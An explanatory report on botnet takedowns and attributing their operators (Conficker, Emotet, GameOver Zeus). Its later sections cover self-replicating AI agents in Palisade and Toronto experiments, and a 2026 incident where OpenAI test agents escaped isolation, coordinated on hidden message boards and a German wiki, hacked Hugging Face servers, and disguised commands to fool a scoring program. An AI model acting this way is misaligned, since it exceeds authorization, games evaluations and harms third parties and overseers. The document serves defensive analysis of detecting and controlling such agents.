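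Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues measured what happened to spam after botnet takedowns in *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data* (2015). They used over 127 billion messages, sent over ten years from 260 providers in 60 countries to addresses that existed only to catch spam. For each provider, they calculated the number of spam-sending addresses per customer. Their model predicts each week's figure mainly from the week before, and has a separate term for each week after a takedown to capture how far the actual figures departed from the prediction.

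Six of the 12 takedowns reduced the number of spam-sending addresses in the first week. After six weeks, only three still showed a reduction, and one of those reductions was small.

| Takedown | Method | First week | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | Cutting off communication | −17% | +45% |
| Waledac, March 2010 | Cutting off communication | No clear change | −4% |
| Bredolab, October 2010 | Seizing servers, arrest | −12% | −17% |
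| Rustock, March 2011 | Seizing servers | −20% | −14% |
| Grum, July 2012 | Cutting off communication | −11% | +49% |
| Virut, January 2013 | Cutting off communication | −22% | +114% |

The two largest lasting reductions followed physical seizures of servers. With so few cases, that could be a coincidence, or the police may have seized servers only where they had prepared the most. The increases are even harder to interpret. The model counts any unusual change in those weeks as an effect of the takedown, and spam from a single provider could jump several hundredfold in a week for unrelated reasons. Its estimate that taking down Virut more than doubled the world's spam-sending machines is hard to believe. Edwards and colleagues attribute most of the long-run fall in spam to other causes, such as better filters and banks' refusal to process spammers' card payments.

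Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Marked for Disruption*, followed three operations for a year from October 2015, using download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software, sampled one day a week. Each had a different aftermath:

- Dridex, which stole bank logins, became busier during a 60-day sinkhole operation. It used more download servers, including more in the United States and Britain, whose police were leading the action. Its activity fell only from March.
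- Dorkbot, a worm that installed other malware, dropped sharply after police seized servers in December 2015. The drop was brief, and the authors found no lasting effect.
- Upatre, whose main job was to install a banking Trojan called Dyre, declined for weeks after Russian police arrested Dyre's operators in November. In April it switched from spreading through email services to a large set of apparently generated domain names.

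Ife and colleagues borrow terms from criminology for these responses. They call Dridex's growth "defiance" and Upatre's move "displacement", but admit that the data can't establish motives. The Dridex sinkhole may have covered only the servers that gave orders, not the ones that distributed the malware.

### When the operator comes back

The operators who returned after a takedown nearly always still had some channel to infected machines. Srizbi's operators returned through domain names that FireEye had stopped paying for, and Emotet's returned through machines infected with TrickBot. Mariposa's operators bribed a domain registrar into giving back their domain names, according to Nadji and colleagues, and then attacked several internet providers. A channel outside the defenders' reach, such as a peer-to-peer fallback or a friendly gang's botnet, is therefore the best warning sign that an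 operator will return.

Whether the operator remains free can also affect whether a botnet returns. In eWeek's *Botnets Keep Springing Back to Life After Takedowns, Damballa CTO Says*, the technology chief of a security company claimed that criminals had rebuilt nearly every botnet, and blamed poor analysis, poor cooperation and the failure to arrest anyone. But an arrest doesn't guarantee that the malware will disappear. eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* notes that Dutch police seized 143 Bredolab servers and caught the man running the botnet, yet a security lab kept finding new Bredolab samples. Somebody else was presumably still using the code.

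### When the copies persist, and when the network dies

Copies can persist without an operator if the software spreads by itself, as Conficker and Mozi do. How long they last depends on the supply of vulnerable machines. Conficker ran on versions of Windows that people were gradually replacing, so it shrank by about a third a year. The supply of machines vulnerable to Mozi seems to be refilling, and its numbers were roughly flat in 2025.

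A botnet dies when its bots can neither find a new server nor spread by themselves. Grum, a spam botnet that defenders cut off in July 2012, seemed to meet both conditions. Atif Mushtaq of FireEye said in eWeek's *Grum botnet shutdown sharply cuts spam levels but for how long* that its bots had no way to reach new servers. In Microsoft's *Researchers knock out the grum botnet*, he said its operators would have to infect hundreds of thousands of new machines to start again. Yet Edwards and colleagues found that the number of spam-sending addresses was up 49 percent six weeks later, though their figure also includes the effect of arrests in another case a month earlier. If both are right, Grum did not come back and its customers sent their spam through other botnets.

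### Botnets that nobody noticed

All of these studies look at botnets that somebody noticed and decided to attack. Ife and colleagues warn of survivorship bias, since the features that make a botnet a target may also affect how it responds. The direction of the bias isn't obvious. Police tend to go after large, well-run botnets, which are probably better at recovering than most, and that would make takedowns look less effective than they are. Police may also choose botnets in which they have found a weak point, which would make takedowns look more effective.

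Follow-up is also uneven. Researchers keep watching botnets that come back, because new samples keep arriving, but those that defenders declare dead get little further attention. Mushtaq's confident forecasts about Grum date from about the time of the shutdown. Most people believed Mozi was gone until a team in Delft built the equipment to look for it.

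## Identifying the people behind a botnet

An operator who stays free can rebuild, so police look for people as well as servers. Police identified some of the people who worked for the Emotet gang, but not its leader, though accounts often say that nobody responsible was found. Accounts often say the same of Conficker, which is partly out of date.

### Who made Conficker

The earliest clues came from the code. Version A first checked for a Ukrainian keyboard and did not infect computers that had one. According to the Rendon Group, some analysts inferred that the author lived in Ukraine or had ties there and did not want to break local law. The check is weak evidence because any programmer could add one to implicate another country. But version B dropped it five weeks later, and someone planting a false trail would probably have kept it.

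Version B also used the MD6 fingerprint function, which its designers had published less than eleven weeks earlier. Whoever wrote the worm was following cryptography research closely, though anyone in any country could read the paper. The worm's sophistication made some people suspect a government, but the Rendon Group found little public evidence for that. In June 2010 it wrote that nobody had publicly identified the author, and it did not know whether one person or several had written the worm.

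The fixed address that version A contacted was a better lead. It belonged to TrafficConverter, a business that paid hackers to spread scareware (fake antivirus programs that frighten people into paying). KrebsOnSecurity reported in 2011 that at least 179,000 internet addresses had sent the site more than 83 million requests in twelve hours on 24 November 2008, all apparently for a page that did not exist. The worm's creators may have been working with the site, or they or a competitor may have wanted to ruin it by flooding it with traffic and attracting the police. Version E installed scareware, which makes it more likely that they were working with the site.

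In June 2011 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced that it had seized cash and at least 74 pieces of computer equipment from a gang it said had used Conficker to install scareware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Disrupts International Cybercrime Rings Distributing Scareware* lists only seizures for this gang, which had taken $72 million from about 960,000 people, so the announcement did not mean that Conficker's creators had been arrested. The two people arrested that week, in Latvia, were accused of a separate scheme that put an infected hotel advertisement on a Minneapolis newspaper's website. Digital Trends' *FBI coordinated raids take down scareware scammers* also reported no arrests in the larger gang at that point. The Record's *Scareware developer arrested in Spain* describes a later arrest that appears to be connected to the case.

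The American press release did not mention Conficker. When KrebsOnSecurity asked, an FBI spokeswoman said there were "indications" that a variant of the worm had delivered some of the scareware. The SBU's announcement also quoted the agent whom the security industry knew as the FBI's lead investigator on Conficker. However, the court records were sealed, and the SBU had illustrated the raid with a photograph from its announcement of a different case the previous autumn. The photograph hurts the SBU's credibility, but the raids are not in doubt, since the Justice Department thanked the SBU as a partner. The link to Conficker is believable, but it doesn't show that the gang wrote the worm. The worm's creators seem to have rented out infected machines for version E, so the scareware sellers could have been customers.

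Mark Bowden, a journalist who had written a book about Conficker, wrote in The New York Times in 2019 that most experts now believed Ukrainian criminals had built it as "a platform for global theft" and that it had grown far beyond what they wanted. Some experts still disagreed. Bowden drew on an unclassified paper from December 2015, published in a journal that a US government working group distributes to a small number of readers with security clearances. He also described charges against several Ukrainians and a Swede. Bekker (2019) summarises his article in *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned*.

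F-Secure's *What we've learned from 10 years of the Conficker mystery* reports that, according to Brian Krebs, some experts see proven connections between Conficker and Peter Levashov, who pleaded guilty in 2018 to running the Kelihos botnet. A connection could mean that he wrote the worm, rented it or knew the people who did.

The best-supported answer is therefore that Ukrainian criminals wrote Conficker, but the public case for it rests on a journalist's account of a paper that few people have read. No one is publicly known to have been convicted of writing Conficker. Microsoft offered a $250,000 reward that depended on a conviction, and nearly ten years later F-Secure had not heard of anyone collecting it.

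### Who ran Emotet

ASIS reported that the Ukrainian police who raided an apartment in January 2021 arrested two people. But in Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian cyberpolice dismantles international hacking scheme*, the authorities said they had identified two Ukrainians and that "measures are being taken to detain them". They did not say whether they had arrested anyone. OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) also reports that police had identified two people and were still looking for others.

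In July 2022 Bertram, the Frankfurt prosecutor, listed searches in Ukraine involving one accused person and two witnesses, followed by interviews, but no arrests. Reports of arrests therefore seem to come from a misreading of "identified", although Ukraine may have detained people later in its own case.

Neither of the two Ukrainians seems to have been the leader. In May 2024 police in Europe and North America began Operation Endgame, a series of actions against malware that opens computers to other criminals. Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024) calls it a follow-up to the Emotet takedown. Soon afterwards the police published a video asking for information about Emotet's alleged mastermind, whom they knew as "Odd". A news item on Vulners quotes the police as asking "Who is he working with? What is his current product?" and lists seven other nicknames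 for him, including Aron, Mors and Veron.

Operation Endgame publicly sought Emotet's leader, but only by the nickname Odd. Europol had just put eight Russians on its most-wanted list, with names and photographs, but SecurityWeek reports that police wanted them over malware other than Emotet, such as Bumblebee, IcedID and TrickBot. SC Media's *More info on Emotet leader sought by international operation* described Odd as still evading arrest, and no report publicly naming Odd has come to light since.

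The police may know more than they have published. heise online's *BKA names identity of the suspected boss of the Trickbot gang* reports that German police did release the name and face of Vitalii Kovalev, previously known as "Stern", during Endgame's second round in 2025. He is the alleged head of TrickBot, the gang whose infected machines were used to bring Emotet back in November 2021.

### From a nickname to a person

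Emotet's operators rented their most important servers, which left payment records. *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (National Crime Agency, 2021) describes how the British agency traced the group's money. Its investigators saw $10.5 million move through the group's accounts on a single virtual currency platform over two years, during which the group spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure. The agency said it could link payment and registration details to criminals who used Emotet, which could include the gang's customers as well as its members.

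Servers also hold evidence, but it takes time to analyze. Investigators were still working through the data from the January 2021 raids when Bertram gave her talk a year and a half later.

Operators also reveal their identities by mistake, sometimes in private conversation. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) describes "Tank", who managed a gang that used a custom version of the Zeus malware to empty the bank accounts of small businesses. Investigators were reading the gang's chats when, on 22 July 2009, Tank told his colleagues that his daughter Miloslava had been born and gave her weight. Gary Warner, a computer forensics researcher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, wrote that Ukrainian records showed only one girl of that name and weight born that day. Her father was Vyacheslav Penchukov, a well-known DJ in Donetsk.

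Nothing in the gang's malware would have led anyone to a birth register. The clue was in the chats.

Police also look for informants through Endgame's website, which addresses the criminals directly and, according to ThreatDown's *Operation Endgame*, hints that others have already come forward. Lawfare describes professionally made videos for them on the site. One message, quoted in Cyber Security News' *Europol Starts Hunting For Emotet Malware Developer And Mastermind*, suggests that both sides could benefit from "an openhearted dialogue".

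Police can also infiltrate a gang. n-tv's *NRW-Polizei gelingt "historischer Erfolg" gegen russische Hacker* (2026) reports that German investigators spent months inside Qilin, a group accused of extorting thousands of companies with ransomware, before an alleged leader was arrested in Tokyo.

### Why it takes so long

Defenders can start cutting off a botnet as soon as they have a copy of the malware, because each copy has to contain a way to reach its operator, but nothing in the copy has to identify who the operator is. The Conficker Working Group held the worm's upcoming domain names twelve weeks after version A appeared, but the paper that Bowden relied on came out seven years after it did.

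Blocking an address requires much less proof than arresting someone. A sinkhole works even if its operator has no idea who runs the botnet, but a prosecutor has to persuade a court that a particular person was using a nickname on a particular day. The evidence is usually spread over several countries, and each country may require a separate legal request.

Collecting evidence can mean letting the criminals keep working. Krebs, who had a source with access to the gang's chats, spent several years phoning companies to warn them that the gang was about to rob them. Some of the calls stopped large thefts, but Tank noticed and wondered in the chats how Krebs knew so much. A takedown alerts a gang more clearly, since operators who lose their servers know that somebody is after them and can wipe their laptops.

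The suspect's own country then has to cooperate. In 2010 the SBU was preparing to search Penchukov's home when, according to people briefed on the case, someone warned him. He destroyed evidence and made sure he was out. The son of Ukraine's president was godfather to the girl whose birth Penchukov had announced in the chat. American prosecutors named Penchukov in an indictment in 2014. Swiss police arrested him in October 2022, more than thirteen years after the birth announcement, when he travelled to Geneva to meet his wife.

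### Naming an operator and stopping a botnet

GameOver Zeus shows that naming a suspect may achieve little without an arrest. Criminals used this botnet of between 500,000 and a million computers to flood websites with traffic and to spread CryptoLocker, a ransomware program. In 2014 American prosecutors publicly accused a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, of running it, and announced at the same time that an international operation had taken it away from its operators. The technical operation, not the accusation, stopped the botnet. Bogachev was still free in November 2022, when KrebsOnSecurity put the FBI's reward for him at $3 million, twelve times what Microsoft had offered for the people who wrote Conficker.

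| Botnet | When defenders cut it off | Alleged leader named | Alleged leader caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker A and B | February 2009 | No agreed name | None known |
| GameOver Zeus | 2014 | 2014 | Not by November 2022 |
| Emotet | January 2021; back in November 2021 | No, only the nickname "Odd" | None known |
| TrickBot | Survived attempts before 2021; hit again in 2024 and 2025 | 2025 | Not when named |

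There is a strong case for taking control of a botnet's machines away from its operators without first identifying them. The people who registered Conficker's domain names to keep its operators out did not know who those operators were. The police could send Emotet's bots a new file because they controlled the servers, and knowing the operators' names would not have helped. Waiting to identify the operators would have left millions of computers open to ransomware.

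John Fokker, a former Dutch police cybercrime investigator, told CyberScoop on the day Europol announced the Emotet takedown that success often depends more on "arresting and detaining the main individuals" for a long time than on seizing infrastructure. The article, *US, European police say they've disrupted the notorious Emotet botnet*, also notes that TrickBot had already survived action by Microsoft and the US military's Cyber Command.

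Operation Endgame has had the same trouble. *Operation Endgame Takes Down Droppers* (Riehle, 2024) reports four arrests, more than 100 servers taken down and the shutdown of several kinds of malware, including Bumblebee. A year later, Riehle's *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* lists Bumblebee as a target again, along with Qakbot, which the FBI had targeted in 2023. The second round produced 20 international arrest warrants, which suggests that the police had reached a conclusion similar to Fokker's. Still, the return of a malware name doesn't prove that the same people are behind it, because someone else may have the code, as seems to have happened with Bredolab after police caught its operator.

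Arrests are also difficult when suspects live in countries that won't extradite them. Warrants matter most when suspects travel, as Penchukov did. For those who stay home, publicity is mainly a nuisance, though it may make partners nervous and customers look elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment says takedowns achieve downtime, which governments and companies can prolong only with sustained effort. That seems true of most of the cases here.

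Conficker is an exception, because its creators gave up a huge botnet although nobody is known to have caught them. Bowden thinks the worm had become "too hot to use" once experts around the world were watching it. If he is right, the fear of being identified had some of the same effect as an arrest. That fear probably works best on criminals who have other ways to make money, and less well on a gang such as Emotet's, which had spent years building one business.

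The people who stop a botnet can also remain unknown. Nobody has publicly identified who sent Mozi's shutdown order, so owners of the infected routers and cameras cannot ask the sender what the replacement program was for.

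## AI agents that copy themselves: what has been shown and how they differ from botnets

People wrote all the code for the botnets described so far, including the code that breaks into new machines. In 2026 two research groups published experiments in which a language model broke into machines and did the copying. The model worked as an agent, using a program called a harness to run commands on a computer and receive the results. To copy itself in full, such an agent has to get into another machine, move its harness and its weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up the model) there, and start the model.

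### Palisade's copying experiments

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gave its agents a single written instruction to get into a target machine and set up a working copy of a model there. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the team counted a run as a success only if the copy answered requests on the new machine. Most of the more than 1,000 runs used versions of Qwen, a family of models whose weights anyone can download.

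Claude and GPT models run only on their makers' servers, so agents built on them could not copy their own weights. The team had these agents copy a Qwen model instead, to estimate what freely available models will be able to do once they are as capable.

| Model | Where the model ran | Runs without a refusal | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100 processors | 47 of 124 | 9 (19%) |
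| Qwen3.6-35B | One A100 processor | 31 of 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 processor | 48 of 59 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Maker's servers | 36 of 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Maker's servers | 36 of 40 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Maker's servers | 47 of 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Maker's servers | 36 of 82 | 12 (33%) |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused so often that it left a working copy in only 7 percent of all its runs against this target. Its refusal rate was erratic, at 62 percent on one target, zero on the next, and 78 percent at the stage after that.

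Breaking in was easier than copying. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but left a working copy in only two. When Qwen runs failed during copying, the usual causes were file transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of room in their working memory. Labs have released stronger models since, so current rates are probably at least as high as those in the table.

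The team also tested whether a copy could make another copy, by starting new attacks on different targets from machines where Qwen3.5-122B had set up a working replica. The success rate fell from 19 percent for the first copy to 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. If each copy had only one attempt, three successful copies in a row would happen about once in a thousand tries, but a copy can try again. At 6 percent, it needs about 16 attempts to produce one successor. Each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so this would take less than a day if the copy could find 16 equally easy targets.

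In a separate test, the team started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with one prompt and did not intervene again. The agent copied itself to the United States, that copy copied itself to Finland, and the copy in Finland copied itself to India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the team stopped it. The test shows that such a chain is possible, but a single run can't show how often one would succeed.

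The targets were very easy to break into. Each ran one web application with one simple flaw and no defences, and the application stored login details for the whole machine, which real applications rarely do. The team told the agent which machine to attack and made sure it had the processors and disk space to run the model. Palisade thinks that finding vulnerable machines with suitable processors is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but it did not test this.

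### The Toronto worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a Toronto-led study, examined how an agent spreads through a whole network. The test network had 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices, and it was sealed off from the internet. In each of 15 runs, one agent started on an attacking machine and ran for seven days without human intervention. The agent used a freely available model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre processor.

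In an average run, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. Copying continued for about five generations on average, and two runs reached a seventh.

The worm gained control in 44 percent of its attempts. Most failures happened because the model picked a sensible approach but wrote faulty code. Since there were many copies, and one could start afresh on a machine where another had given up, the worm took over a larger share of the network's machines than that rate suggests. Once it controlled a machine, it copied itself there 88 percent of the time, partly because of the researchers' own programming. The model had kept making mistakes when it installed itself, so the group wrote tools that did most of the installation and left the model to deal with whatever went wrong.

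The copies also shared stolen passwords and reserved targets so that no two attacked the same machine. Most of the 33 machines had no processor that could run the model, so the copies on them sent requests to infected machines that had one. If one of those machines went down, the requests went to another.

This sharing is less well tested than the spread. The group had only 30 suitable processors for all its parallel runs, so every copy in the main experiment used a common pool of them, regardless of what the worm had captured. In a separate test on real processors, the worm installed the model and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts. The group argues that the pool did not inflate the number of infected machines, but says it may have made the worm seem to spread faster than it really would.

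Like Palisade's targets, the Toronto machines were easy to attack. Each had at least one planted flaw, and none had antivirus software, an active firewall or anyone monitoring it. The worm was limited too, because the researchers deliberately left out anything that would help it hide. Its own records were still unreliable, since it sometimes rewrote its code after a failure, so the researchers checked each machine directly before counting it as infected.

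### The break-in at Hugging Face

The hacks that AI agents have carried out outside laboratories were harder than any in these experiments, but the agents did not copy themselves. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI tested the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, with the usual safeguards off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the exercises, some of which were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many of those stuck on unsolved exercises found that they could leave messages for each other on the server that supplied their software packages, and then found a way through it to the internet.

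The evaluation organisation METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. By then they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had got them. They were looking for a way to fool the program. OpenAI's version of it did not check how the answers were obtained.

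Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published with its summary. To keep control of the servers, they installed a small script that fetched new commands every five seconds from a public page on Hugging Face's site and posted the results there. The servers were in effect a small botnet operated by the agents.

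The agents did not replicate. They ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, and OpenAI's accounts describe no copying of model weights to anyone else's computers. Their numbers grew because OpenAI's test launched more of them. Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately or a single agent with offshoots, but found 1,200 separate runs (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). Information did carry over from one run to the next. OpenAI cleared the first message board in early July, and agents had built another by 8 July. On 19 July, agents based on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package server.

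Hugging Face noticed the activity first, and had stopped it and begun to reconstruct it before OpenAI made the connection, as OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to go through the logs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, according to its disclosure, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog.

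OpenAI had missed several chances to notice. An internal team saw agents using the message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to the hacking test, and they advised that the test did not need to stop. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether any of OpenAI's data was affected.

The two companies identified the source of the attack by comparing evidence on 20 July, nine days after the first command ran on Hugging Face's servers. After an alert on 19 July about its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. When OpenAI passed these on, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same third-party account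 in its own investigation. The search for Conficker's writers took years, but OpenAI was not trying to hide. It had its own logs, contacted Hugging Face and went public the following day. An operator that wanted to stay unknown would not have come forward, although the server address might still have identified it.

OpenAI then worked to shut down every job that used the research model's family, and by 23 July staff reported that they had finished. Six days later, on 29 July, they found another version of the model still running, even though OpenAI had built and launched the model and owned the machines.

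Cotra's personal forecast is that within about six months of the incident, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company. She bases it on how much further these agents went than the cheating researchers had documented half a year earlier. The agents she studied made little effort to hide from people, but they did practise disguising commands in their own records to mislead the scoring program. METR found small examples of this in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

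In the weeks after OpenAI's case, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### The German wiki

The other incident, on a little-known German-language programming wiki called DseWiki, was less of a break-in. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that researchers found more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made there in May and June 2026, or about 250 a day. The edits went undetected until late August. *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (TechSpot, 2026), which relays reporting by Reuters, describes a bulletin board where the agents shared answers.

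Nothing copied itself in this case either. The agents left text on web pages and ran somewhere else. Outsiders traced the edits to OpenAI before the company had said anything publicly, and by 7 September OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents used the wiki to coordinate. The company had kept quiet about this for weeks, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026).

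Also in May and June, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving each other notes on the package server. OpenAI thinks this habit grew out of training models to work in teams. That is a plausible explanation for the wiki too, though the wiki, unlike the package server, was in public view the whole time.

Agents have broken into real, defended systems without copying themselves, and they have copied themselves between machines that researchers had left open. Nobody has reported an agent doing both at once. Such an agent would differ from a botnet in four ways that matter to the people trying to stop it.

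### Agents don't need orders

After Conficker was cut off from its writers, it kept spreading but got no new programs to run. An agent can keep working without new programs. Palisade's agents passed the original prompt to each copy, so every copy started with the whole plan. The Toronto worm ran for a week without a message from anyone. Cutting off the person who launched such agents leaves active copies behind, which is worse for defenders, and the problem will grow as models get better at long tasks.

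The agents in both experiments chose their methods, but people had chosen the goal. The evidence Palisade collects on whether a model would start copying itself unasked is mixed. Britain's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests by late 2025, although models' measured ability to replicate had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years. Another team found that more than half of the models it tested tried to replicate when it pressured them to keep a service running. The Hugging Face agents went far outside their task without anyone telling them to, but they were pursuing a test score and do not seem to have been trying to ensure their own survival.

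Agents' independence also gives defenders some opportunities. An agent can refuse, as the Qwen models often did, and some of OpenAI's agents read the message board, judged the attack wrong and left. Agents can also be too trusting. One of OpenAI's agents stopped after concluding that running code on Hugging Face's servers was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted the word "GO", whereas a Conficker bot would have checked for a signature. And because a prompt is written in ordinary language, whoever finds a copy may be able to read what it is for, while nobody ever found out what Conficker was for.

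None of these openings is very reliable. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing, and OpenAI is now training its models not to follow instructions from unauthorised sources. A careful author could also keep the prompt encrypted until the agent needs it.

### Model weights are large

Conficker was well under a megabyte, so an infected computer could send it to the next one in less than a second. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 119 gigabytes. They take 16 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second, which is common between servers, and 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second.

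This helps defenders, because a transfer of that size stands out on most networks. It stands out less at companies with the processors the agent needs, because they routinely move large models around. Palisade's agents also used several methods of transfer. Without anyone suggesting it, some skipped the transfer and downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face, which a network owner would have seen only as an ordinary download from a popular site.

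This advantage is shrinking as models get smaller. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about one byte for each of its 122 billion parameters (the learned numbers). At the same rate, Qwen3.6-27B would take up about 27 gigabytes, and it made working copies more often than the larger model did. The Toronto worm avoids the size problem on most machines because copies that use another machine's model need only the harness. Size will still slow an agent down compared with an ordinary worm, but defenders shouldn't expect it to stop an agent.

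### Capable models need strong processors

Mozi runs on home routers, but Qwen3.5-122B needs two H100 processors, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, and the smaller Qwen models need one A100, at $1 to $2 an hour. Few of the servers that an attacker can reach over the internet have comparable hardware. This scarcity is the strongest protection defenders currently have, and it requires no action from anyone.

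An agent that uses a hosted model has to copy only its harness, which can run on any computer, but the company hosting the model can cut the agent off. OpenAI's agents kept attacking OpenAI's own network after Hugging Face had stopped them on its servers, until OpenAI ended the test. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* uses an open-weight model partly because no company can then refuse the worm's requests or limit how many it makes.

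A copy on a machine without a suitable processor can also borrow one from another infected machine. Only 5 of the 33 Toronto machines stood in for computers with such a processor, and the design lets all the rest depend on machines like those. This resembles Emotet's reliance on a small number of servers, except that the infected machines take over from each other when one disappears. Nobody knows how well it would work in practice. The main runs used the researchers' pool of processors, so they could not show whether a few captured processors can run the model for twenty copies.

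The shortage of suitable machines is only a temporary protection. Qwen3.6-27B, on one processor, made working copies as often as GPT-5.4 did and six times as often as Claude Opus 4, which was one of the best models available a year earlier. It is also small enough to meet a common definition of what a top consumer graphics card can run. Zhou and Freeman estimate that models on cheap household devices may be months away from copying themselves. Even if they are too optimistic about small models by a year or two, the shortage would still only be a delay.

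### Agents can devise new attacks

Conficker could infect machines only by the few methods its writers had built in, so owners who blocked those methods were safe until a new version came out. An AI agent examines each machine and works out an attack for it, so fixing one vulnerability does not protect a machine that has another.

Publishing a flaw also becomes more dangerous. The Toronto group added three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Given the published descriptions, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Many organisations take weeks or months to install a fix, and a worm that receives the announcement the same day could exploit the flaw until then.

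The Hugging Face incident is better evidence of how far this can go, because nobody had planted flaws for the agents to find. They found several that the software's makers did not know about, in systems with professional security staff. However, hundreds of agents pooled their results and used very large amounts of computing power that OpenAI paid for, advantages an escaped copy would lack. A small model on one stolen processor could not have done the same in July 2026. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon have comparable abilities.

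Inventing attacks is slow, however. Conficker went from its first infections to more than a million computers in about five weeks. The Toronto worm took a week to reach 20 machines, all of them vulnerable, and its numbers grew roughly linearly, whereas an ordinary worm's would have multiplied. More than half of its attacks also failed, and each failure can leave a trace in a log. Nobody was reading the logs in the Toronto network, so the experiment cannot show how many of those 20 machines the worm would have reached if a defender had been monitoring them.

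## Which control abilities outsiders could recover over AI agents

Defenders recovered some control over botnets by getting hold of something the infected machines depended on, such as a list of domain names, a command server or an address the operators had given up. Self-copying AI agents depend on other things, above all a model, so outsiders' options would depend mainly on where the model runs.

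### Two agents and what they need

Suppose a criminal tells two agents to break into company networks and copy themselves there. The first, a hosted agent, installs only its harness on each hacked machine. At every step, the harness sends what it has found to a model company's servers and carries out the commands that come back. The second, a self-contained agent, copies the weights of a downloadable model onto hacked servers with strong processors and runs the model there.

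| What the agent needs | Who can withhold it from the hosted agent | Who can withhold it from the self-contained agent |
|---|---|---|
| A working model | The model company | Nobody, once the weights have arrived |
| Processors for the model | The model company | The owner of each hacked server |
| A machine for the harness | The owner of each hacked machine | The owner of each hacked server |
| A network connection | Network operators | Network operators |
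| Money | Payment firms that handle the account's bills | Nobody, because the processors are stolen |

Many agents would fall between these two, such as one that runs its own model on processors rented from a cloud provider. METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication" concerns agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown, according to Palisade's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. What defenders can do depends on how the agent acquires those resources. A cloud provider can take back the processors it rents out, but a company whose machines were hacked has to notice the break-in before it can act.

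### Observability

Defenders could detect bots because they contacted predictable addresses. A hosted agent contacts its model company at every step, and it sends far more data than a bot did. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the company logs the input, output, time and account for each request. The company could read the agent's instructions in those logs, whereas nobody ever learned from the sinkholes what Conficker was for.

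The company has to know which records to read, though. It sees the requests to its model and the victims see the attack on their machines, but neither sees both. OpenAI had complete logs of the agents that broke into Hugging Face and still missed several chances to notice them.

Defenders have no such log for the self-contained agent, and no list of domain names to work out in advance. Once the weights had arrived, a copy in Palisade's experiments needed nothing from outside the machine. Defenders would have to rely on a combination of weaker signs.

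The owner of a hacked server could notice a very large file transfer, busy processors, new software for running models, or probes of neighbouring machines. Palisade lists these signs but warns that they are easy to miss, partly because its agents set up each copy differently. Palisade cites a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. If each copy made one new copy a day, one copy would become about a thousand in that time, provided the agents found enough suitable machines.

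Network telescopes would still detect agents that probe the internet at random. Outsiders would have trouble telling whose probes these were, because an agent writes its own attacks and so has no equivalent of the fixed download command that identifies Mozi.

Decoys look more promising. Defenders could set up a server with a suitable processor and an obvious flaw, let the agent copy itself there, and study the copy. A Conficker defender spotted version C similarly, on a computer infected on purpose. Defenders might learn more from a captured agent than from a captured worm, because Palisade's copies carried their original prompt in plain language. Capturing one copy wouldn't show defenders how many others existed or where they were, unless the copies were in touch with each other.

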